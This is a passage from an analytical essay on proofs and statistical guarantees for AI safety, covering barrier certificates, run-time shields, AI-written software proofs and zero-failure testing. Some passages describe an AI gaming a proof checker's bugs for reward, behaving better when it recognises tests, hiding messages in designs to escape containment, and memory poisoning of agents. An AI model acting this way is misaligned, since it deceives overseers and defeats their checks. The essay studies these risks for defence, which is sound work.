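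They still want tests as part of a portfolio. They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for world models but weaker evidence for proofs, since bridge engineers calculate with approximate models and add a safety margin.

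### Barrier certificates

A safety proof for a moving machine has to cover all future time and every starting state, which no number of simulations can do. A barrier certificate makes simulation unnecessary. It is a function B that gives each state of the machine a number, positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state the conditions for a version that leaves the controller a choice of actions:

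1. Every state with B ≥ 0 is safe.
2. In every state with B ≥ 0, the controller has some action for which dB/dt ≥ −α(B), where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0.

On the boundary B is zero, so the second condition requires that B does not fall there. Further inside, B may fall, but only at a limited speed that shrinks to zero near the boundary. A machine that starts with B ≥ 0 and sticks to such actions never leaves the safe side. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the action, the second condition becomes

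∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇B(x)·g(x)·u] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where ∇B is the slope of B in each state variable.

Take a water tank with a heater, in a room at 20 °C. Its temperature x changes by

dx/dt = u − 0.1(x − 20)

degrees per minute, where the controller sets the heating u between 0 and 8. The water must never pass 80 °C, but at full power it would settle at 100 °C. Try B(x) = 75 − x and α(B) = 0.5B. The first condition holds, because B ≥ 0 means that x is at most 75. For the second, B changes at the rate 0.1(x − 20) − u, so the controller needs

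0.1(x − 20) − u + 0.5(75 − x) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 35.5 − 0.4x

At 60 °C the limit is 11.5, more than the heater can deliver, so any action is allowed. At 70 °C it is 7.5, and at 75 °C it is 5.5, the rate at which the tank loses heat. Switching the heater off always satisfies the limit, so an allowed action always exists. If the heater stays within this limit, the water will never pass 75 °C, whatever kind of learned controller runs it.

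The proof can also allow for uncertainty about the room's temperature. If the room may be as warm as 30 °C, the tank may lose heat more slowly, so the limit drops to 34.5 − 0.4x, or 4.5 at 75 °C. The water then heats up a little more slowly, but the proof covers every room up to 30 °C. If someone wrapped the tank in perfect insulation, however, the new limit would let the water climb towards 86 °C. The proof would still be correct about the tank in the world model, but that model would no longer describe the real tank.

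### Proofs for learned certificates

A certificate for a water tank is easy to guess. For more complicated machines, researchers train a neural network to serve as B and then try to prove that it meets both conditions. This resembles verifying an image classifier, except that the second condition involves the network's slope multiplied by the machine's motion.

Vertovec and colleagues compute straight-line bounds for the network's value, its slope and the motion. They then need a bound on the product of two uncertain quantities, p and q. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and so

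pq ≥ p₀·q + q₀·p − p₀·q₀

The right-hand side no longer multiplies one unknown by another. Where the bounds are too loose to show whether the conditions hold, the method splits the state space into smaller cells, much as branch and bound does. It verified larger networks than earlier methods that pass the exact conditions to a general-purpose logic solver, and it isn't restricted to ReLU networks.

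The number of state variables is a harder limit to overcome than the size of the network. Dividing each variable's range into 100 pieces gives 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Verifiers avoid much of this by splitting only where they have to, but the published tasks are still small. The cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, consists of nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each of its networks combines a certificate with the controller, the equations of motion and the safety constraints, so an ordinary verifier can check them as one network. The best tools refuted half of the certificates tested in 2026. Some refutations were to be expected, because the designers supply two certificates for each task, one only pre-trained and the other fine-tuned.

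Other benchmarks in the same competition also put a neural network in the world model. In one, the property to prove is that a drone moving in a vertical plane returns to its target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a relative of the barrier certificate whose value must keep falling as the drone moves. A small network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the equations. This is a level 1 world model on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, and how well it imitates a real drone has to be established separately. In another benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images this network can generate, which may not include what a real camera would record in fog.

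Researchers are making these methods easier to use. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, to control problems, and *BarrierBench* (2025) is a benchmark for language models that attempt such safety proofs.

### Run-time shields

A large learned controller may be far too complicated for a proof that covers everything it will do. With a run-time shield, the proof only has to cover a simple backup controller, which takes over when the learned controller proposes an unsafe action.

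Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 8 m/s², and needs v²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Call a state recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. Every half-second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The shield uses the world model to calculate the state half a second later.
3. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.

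At 40 metres, the learned controller proposes to hold the car's speed. This would bring the car to 30 metres, so the shield allows it. Half a second later the controller proposes the same again, which would bring the car to 20 metres. The shield blocks this, the backup brakes from 30 metres, and the car stops with 5 metres to spare, without anyone having had to prove anything about the learned controller.

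In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a backup can take over from a learned controller. The architecture checks at least two steps ahead, because a switch to the backup takes effect at the next step. Ammann says this also simplifies the specification, because the verifier needs only a proof that the backup can still recover, not a full definition of safe behaviour for the learned controller.

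The method depends on a working backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that shutting the system down is often not enough, because a moving car, for example, is dangerous without a controller.

### Whether the model is close enough to the world

Dickson (2024) gives the fullest critique of these ideas in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever had one for the behaviour of a machine in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the lander's computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software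 would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers work directly on what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong, but argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can challenge them. Ammann adds that a model doesn't have to be exact, provided it is a sound over-approximation, one that includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, it could give an upper bound of 30 °C for a room's temperature instead of an exact value.

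She gives the same answer to another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can measure the starting state of a complicated system. He cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof that works with ranges does not need measurements like these, though an exact prediction would.

However, conservative bounds can make a system impractical. The car's shield assumed braking at 8 m/s². On a wet road the brakes may manage only 5 m/s², and the car needs 40 metres to stop. On ice they may manage 1 m/s², and it needs 200 metres. A shield that always assumes ice is sound, but nobody could drive through a town with it. One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". That is too strong for a water tank, but it is a fair challenge for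 a city street, since no carmaker offers a proof that its cars won't crash. Because the guarantee is conditional, monitoring a system in use is still useful, though the same reader thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. For example, a thermometer in the room checks the condition on which the tank's proof depends.

Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system makes two decisions a second, this lower bound is 99.3% after an hour but practically zero after a year, or 63 million steps. Partly for this reason, they suggest deploying a system for a limited time and stopping it unless it passes verification again. Verifying the system again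 only helps if someone also compares the model with what has happened since, because otherwise the errors keep accumulating.

A capable AI system makes this worse, because a planner that searches for actions that look good in the model will tend to find ones that look good because the model is wrong. An error rate measured under ordinary operation may therefore be far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same effect in specifications as Goodhart's law. A stand-in for harm can track real harm well until a system starts to optimise it. A sound bound still holds under this kind of search, unlike a good average fit to the data.

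An electricity grid is a favourable case because its physics is well understood and operators already express its limits as numbers. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network predicts how to run a grid as demand changes. The verifier checks the worst violation of four kinds of limit: the power balance at each node, the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the voltage. But the designers acknowledge that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. Because of this gap between model and world, a guarantee for a grid controller covers only a stated range of demand and equipment faults. It remains useful as long as the operator can tell when the grid leaves that range and has a safe backup.

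### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dickson's objections are strongest where the outcome depends on human bodies or minds. One of his examples is a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

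One response is to prove something easier. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which started much of this debate, called proofs the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. It proposes designing systems for proof from the start, by combining simple hardware and software modules that each have their own proof. A DNA synthesiser designed this way could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, or make only sequences that a safety board has approved. A reader's comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that Dickson attacks a far more ambitious proof than the one proposed. But the easier proof guarantees less, because it shows only that the machine follows the list. Biologists still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

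Ammann wants to go further, with a conservative test for viruses. The test would check whether each protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus get through the surface of a human cell, and reject the sequence if any could. It would not require simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The simplification is clever but covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Ammann says the wider defence system she would build on this test is too hard for current capabilities.

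There is little dispute that this approach is unpromising for chatbots. Dickson points out that the builder of a world model could not know who will read an answer or where they will post it, and that even a genuine photograph misleads people when it appears out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same difficulty in requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. They consider requiring instead that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Ammann also thinks natural language is too open for the approach to be promising. A shield would not help either, because although it could easily fall back on refusing to answer, it has no way to calculate when it should.

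No one can prove in general that a chatbot is harmless, because there is no specification of harmlessness to prove it against. This is hardly a problem for a grid controller, whose specification can be a list of voltages and power flows. A self-driving car is somewhere in between, because engineers can define a collision, but whether the car avoids one depends on what other people do.

Ammann's proposal is also meant to cover systems clever enough to manipulate the people who use them. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would make a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The proposal avoids the need for one by containing the AI, so that people never talk to it and receive only solutions that the verifier has passed. A hostile system might still hide a message in the details of a design, so Ammann would require a proof that the solution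 is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have just one good answer, so she also allows a looser rule that limits how much the system can choose. Either rule excludes every use in which people read free text from the system, and the same reader reasonably asks how much valuable work would remain.

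### How much AI can help

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI itself to make their programme feasible soon. This expectation looks sound for proofs, and even Dickson grants that AI will help with them. A proof is easy to check, so the system that found it doesn't need to be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover that interacts only with a proof checker and learns little about the outside world, which would limit its opportunities to do harm. AI also already writes verification tools, such as Vibecheck.

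A program can check that a proof follows from a world model, but only observation can show that the model fits the world. Ammann therefore wants AI to assist with modelling without taking it over. The AI would draft parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, and human experts would audit the result. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. That may be true, but an AI's accurate model is of little use for a guarantee if people can't read it.

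Dickson doubts that AI will help with modelling before superintelligence arrives, which he considers too late. He argues that human experts have already spent millions of hours on problems such as simulating cells, so more labour at their level might change little. How much this matters depends on whether the science exists. For a grid it does, and AI is well suited to the remaining work of writing it down. The science is missing for the effects of an unknown virus or of a chatbot's answer. Dickson's objection concerns timing, so it does not apply to a guarantee that someone has already obtained.

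Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary software that AI writes and verifies. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes this where it works but doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Systems that do those tasks would still need some other kind of evidence.

### Whether the proof belongs to the machine

Someone who buys a machine that comes with a proof also needs to know that the proof applies to that machine. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily rule out a hidden backdoor or a defective chip. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, since its users cannot tell which system is answering them. He concludes that such guarantees would require continual physical inspections, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to the inspections.

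Ammann's answer is to tie each proof to its system with cryptographic authentication and to run the system on tamper-resistant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, so that a compromised machine can no longer pass as the original. Until such hardware is in place, Dickson's objection means that the user of a remote chatbot has no guarantee, even if someone works out how to specify harm. A grid operator owns the equipment and can inspect it, so meeting the objection there mostly means extra cost. The operator still has to trust the programs that run the controller and its shield, because one bug in them can defeat the guarantee even when the proof about the grid is correct.

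## Mathematical proofs about the software around AI models

Most of the code in an AI system is ordinary software. Developers can usually state exactly what it should do, which avoids the main obstacle to proofs about neural networks. Inference code loads a model's parameters and does the arithmetic that turns a request into an answer. Access controls limit who can use the model or copy its parameters. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often run in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Shields and monitors are partly or wholly ordinary software, and most of the code that AI writes is ordinary software too.

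A proof about a sandbox can hold no matter what the model does. Suppose the theorem is that no program in the sandbox ever changes a file outside one folder. The proof covers anything the program might attempt, so it applies to a helpful model, a confused one and one that is trying to get out. It doesn't cover what the model does with the files inside the folder. Similarly, if an agent has permission to send email, a verified mail program will correctly deliver a harmful message. Verified inference code could remove some of the rounding problems that undermine proofs about networks, but it would run harmful and harmless models equally accurately.

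*PerMIT* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's memory. Agents that keep notes between sessions are vulnerable to anyone who can plant text in those notes. The proof checker Lean has verified the project's theorem about the integrity of the agent's actions for a program with a single user. The researchers did not put their protocol for many users or their probability bounds into a form that Lean can check.

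Mathematical proofs about software used to be rare because they took so much work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. It has only about 8,700 lines of code, but *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that its specification alone took experts years.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, showed how far AI has lowered this barrier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The aim was to protect software from attack, because AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that Anthropic considers the standard defences insufficient.

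The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a short program, called a fuzz test, that passes the generated bytes to some part of the library. This already implies a specification, because the library shouldn't crash whatever the bytes are. The project converted existing fuzz tests into theorems of roughly this form:

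for every input b under 64 MB, running the program on b ends in a normal exit

A program exits normally if it does not crash, makes no memory-safety error (such as writing outside the space reserved for some data) and fails no assertion (a check that developers built into the code). Claude proved normal exits for 239 entry points, each used to start one fuzz test, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

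The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program called Rocq checks every step.

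The no-crash property is modest. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover parts of a library that the fuzz test never calls. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of much stronger properties for the reference code of the Signal messaging protocol. Google DeepMind's agents proved, among other things, forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

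### How a failed proof exposes a bug

Suppose a file announces a block of n bytes, where n is a 32-bit number. The program adds a 4-byte header and copies everything into a 64-byte buffer, after checking that n + 4 is at most 64. To show that the copy fits, the prover has to establish

if (n + 4) mod 2^32 ≤ 64, then n ≤ 60

The "mod 2^32" is there because 32-bit numbers start again at zero after 4,294,967,295. The statement is true for almost every n. But if n is 4,294,967,292, the sum wraps round to zero, the check passes, and the program tries to copy over four billion bytes into a space for 60. The prover cannot prove the statement for this case, which describes the bug. Only four values of n have this effect, so a fuzzer that picked n at random would hit one about once in a billion tries. Real fuzzers do better because they deliberately try extreme values. If a developer changes the check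 to n ≤ 60, the proof succeeds.

A failed proof attempt suggests a bug but does not confirm one. The theorem may be true but hard to prove, or it may need an assumption that nobody wrote down. Running the program on the suspect input usually shows whether the bug is real.

According to OpenNET, Claude used this method to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) report similar results for the interpreter that runs almost all Python code. Their agents copied its functions into Lean line by line, tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about the copies. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of the interpreter and had 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code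 crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

An informal proof may be enough to find bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which break implicit rules about how software should work, often without crashing it. The simplest methods did best. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) identifies these as plain code review and informal proofs, in which the model tries to argue that a program is correct and looks at where the argument fails. An informal proof that succeeds is much weaker evidence of correctness than a formal one, because no proof checker has verified it.

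### The conditions attached to the proofs

Anthropic's theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running on a mathematical model of Linux. They cover one thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. They don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, where a program loads shared libraries as it starts.

Few users meet all these conditions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified programs used musl, a simpler C library. A different processor uses different machine instructions, so the proof doesn't cover the version that runs on an ordinary PC. It is still good evidence that the other versions are correct, because most bugs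 are in the source code that all versions share.

A proof about compiled code depends heavily on the processor, but it still shrinks the trusted base because it doesn't rely on the compiler. A proof about source code relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly, and compilers have bugs.

Leip's own project, at the security firm Zellic, moved closer to real machines by proving a theorem about a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The project began in mid-September 2026 and had the proof by 30 October. The routine for comparing two pieces of text shows why x86 is harder. It takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl and 316 in the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor. The theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system on which requests for memory never fail, and no outside interference. It still holds if the program crashes while starting up, before it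 reaches the developer's own code.

The software that serves large AI models runs on many threads and on graphics processors, so it does not meet the conditions of either project. The libraries around it, which unpack files and read untrusted data, fit those conditions much better.

### When the specification is wrong

A checked proof can still mislead if the specification is wrong. ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, stores some numbers in compressed form. To restore a number from its compressed value y, which has d bits, a program calculates 3329·y/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor and then round down:

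(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported an error in the specification for libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. The decompression formula added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). The constant 1664 is correct in the compression formula just above it, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 4 and y = 0, the decompression formula gives 104 instead of 0.

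The program itself used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed, but nobody had run the proof. The build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module without checking it, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software found two more errors that had gone undetected in the same way. The specification of encryption was missing a step, and the module's proofs included a false lemma that any number of up to 12 bits fits into one bit.

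Cryspen had publicly responded to earlier bug reports from the same firm. It said that one of those bugs was in a fallback for a particular type of machine, that another was in "an unverified wrapper", and that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. The three later findings don't quite contradict this, because they all concern specifications and proofs, and the running code was correct in each place. But a customer who read "verified" in the documentation would have expected a checked proof, and these modules had none by default.

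Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute and sells security services. It also overstates one point, claiming that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d that it lists. When d is 11, the two agree on more than two-thirds of inputs. The example with 104 is correct, though, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

### When the fault lies beneath the verified code

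lean-zip is a program for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. One of its main theorems states that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes an attack on it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and then set Claude to fuzz what remained.

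In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, and this sum could wrap round just as n + 4 did in the example above. With n at its maximum of 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a program to read far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

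Claude also crashed lean-zip's archive reader with a small file labelled as containing several exabytes of data. This failure was simpler because no theorem covered the archive reader.

The experiment is good evidence for verification and against careless claims about it. Programs that unpack ZIP files have a long history of memory errors, yet a determined attacker found none in the code the proofs covered. But attackers can also exploit bugs in the code the proofs don't cover.

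### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense they produce. The checker is a small program, and Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it.

Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues verified a central part of Rocq in Rocq itself. Their paper, *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), notes that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in the checker, then called Coq. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. A mathematician who stumbled on such a bug would probably notice that something was off, but a model rewarded for getting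 proofs accepted might keep searching until it found one, as a planner finds the errors in a world model. Lean users therefore increasingly check new proofs with a separate validation tool called Comparator.

Simpler checkers have worse records. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any program that could touch invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. Faisal reports that Claude wrote a five-line program, with no code marked unsafe, that the compiler accepts even though it reads memory after it has been released. The compiler bug that allowed this was more than seven years old. Claude also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the core of the operating system. Anyone who relies on that verifier to contain an AI agent has those flaws in their trusted base.

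### From a requirement in words to a formal one

Even with a perfect checker and runtime, somebody has to turn a requirement in ordinary language into a formal statement. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) uses the term "formalization fidelity" for how well that statement captures what people wanted, and separates it from the soundness of the verifier. Even a sound verifier cannot check fidelity. An engineer can approve a formalization, but Tan describes this approval as "a recorded act, not a proof of its fidelity".

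Tan tried this on the design of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Passing them meant that the shape met its formal description, which doesn't guarantee that the wing would hold. The stress calculations then gave favourable numbers, but there wasn't enough evidence that those numbers had settled as the calculation grid became finer, so under Tan's procedure the question went to an engineer.

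Whether a formal statement captures the intended guarantee often depends on facts outside the software. "The agent opens no network connection" is a faithful version of "the agent leaks no data" only if nobody copies the agent's files to another computer. A formal version of "the program doesn't crash" stays much closer to the intended meaning, which helps explain why the Anthropic project could cover so many libraries.

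Language models are still unreliable at this step. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, in which a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote the statement in Lean but specified that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is never true and anything follows from it, including the wrong answer. Lean will therefore correctly accept a proof of this statement. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

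The description of the program can also be inaccurate. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a widely used distributed database, they got essentially the textbook version of its algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Working directly on compiled programs, as Anthropic and Zellic did, avoids this error because no one has to write a separate description of the program.

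Sometimes there is no precise requirement for a formal specification to match. In the October project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it behaves as Python should. But Python has no exact written definition, as Andrews and Zhang explain, so the team had to rely on tests against the standard interpreter for evidence that the proof applies to real Python. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET reports that the rest were known edge cases.

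### What people still have to check

When proofs are easy to produce, the work shifts to the statements and assumptions. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, 250 times less to read. That is still a long and very dense document, and a single wrong constant in it could have the same effect as the constant 1664 had in libcrux. Leip points out that some of this work is needed only once, because the same description of a processor serves every program that runs on it. The statements about each program need separate attention.

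Besides reading a specification, a reviewer can test it on cases with known answers. Decompressing zero would have exposed Cryspen's error at once. A reviewer can also ask for one example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, which would have caught the assumption that 3^x = 5 for some whole number x. Another check is to break the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem is too weak. AI can do much of this work, but it shouldn't make the final judgment yet, because AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

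Somebody independent of the supplier also has to run the checker with every shortcut switched off and confirm that the verified program is the one in use. Ordinary tests are still necessary after the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats a coding agent as an unreliable producer and checks its security software in four ways: first proofs, then test cases with published answers, trial connections to other people's software, and measurements of whether the running time reveals secrets. Only the trial connections check how the protocol behaves with a partner that the agent didn't write.

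Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties instead. Experts spent years on the seL4 proof, so readers could assume they had chosen a property worth proving, and other researchers then examined the result and built on it. AI now produces far more proofs than that community can examine. A company that describes its agent sandbox as verified should therefore state which actions the theorem rules out, on which processor, and under what assumptions. The theorem will still not cover what the model does with the access it has, so evidence about that has to come from measurement.

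## Statistical guarantees and what happens to them when conditions change

The simplest measurement is a test with no failures. Suppose a company gives its AI agent 300 tasks in a sandbox, and the agent never tries to send out a private file. The true rate of such attempts may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

### What a failure-free test shows

Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p left satisfies

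(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 trials without a failure for a rate below 10% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Raising the confidence to 99.9%, the level in the randomized smoothing example, takes only about 2.3 times as many trials, because the 3 becomes 6.9.

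For a failure rate of 1%, the rule gives 300 trials, in line with the 299 bleeds in the head-scan example. For a rate of one in a million, it gives 3 million trials, which would take almost a year of continuous running at ten seconds each. Any change to the system during that time restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers ten million requests a day would fail about ten times a day.

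Drug safety has relied on this "rule of 3" for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. This matters for AI too, because if an automatic grader detects only half of an agent's leaks, 300 trials with no detected leaks put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detectable leaks, and the true rate could be 2%.

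Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a safety test provides when a model gives no harmful answers. AdvBench, a public safety test, has 520 prompts. A model that answers 0.5% of such prompts harmfully is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result as one that answers 1% harmfully, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to get a clean result as one with a rate of 0.1%, so the result barely helps distinguish between those rates. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

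A better search for failures can help more than a larger sample. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an attack is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. One failed attack is therefore as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts without a failure are that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But this calculation depends on knowing the team's two success rates, and measuring them requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

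### What independence demands

The 3/n rule requires each trial to be an independent random draw from the operating conditions. Suppose a test of 300 prompts consists of ten requests, each in 30 wordings. If all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials, and the 95% limit is 26% instead of 1%. The rule also doesn't cover people who deliberately search for a failing input, because they don't draw at random and may find a one-in-a-million fault on the first day. It also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because the trials then don't represent operating conditions.

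Published results often don't fit the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can serve as n in the formula. A reported 0% with no number of trials is even less informative, since it may be a small rate rounded down.

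With agents, it also matters what happens after a failed attempt. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, by splitting the task into steps and starting the agent several times at each one. A clean record means that the agent never succeeded. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record shows about a longer campaign of attempts.

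Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results are still consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at every step, because 0.912 to the power of 40 is about 0.025. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support the 1% limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's success rate at each step is no higher in use than from the prepared starting points, an assumption the test doesn't check.

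A hidden common cause can make such a calculation badly wrong. For example, a task might have two steps, each with a 1% chance of success. If the successes are independent, one attempt at each step completes the task once in 10,000 campaigns. That rises to once in 100 if both steps succeed exactly when the same condition holds, such as a server being left unprotected. Testing each step separately would show a 1% success rate in both cases.

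### Conformal prediction, step by step

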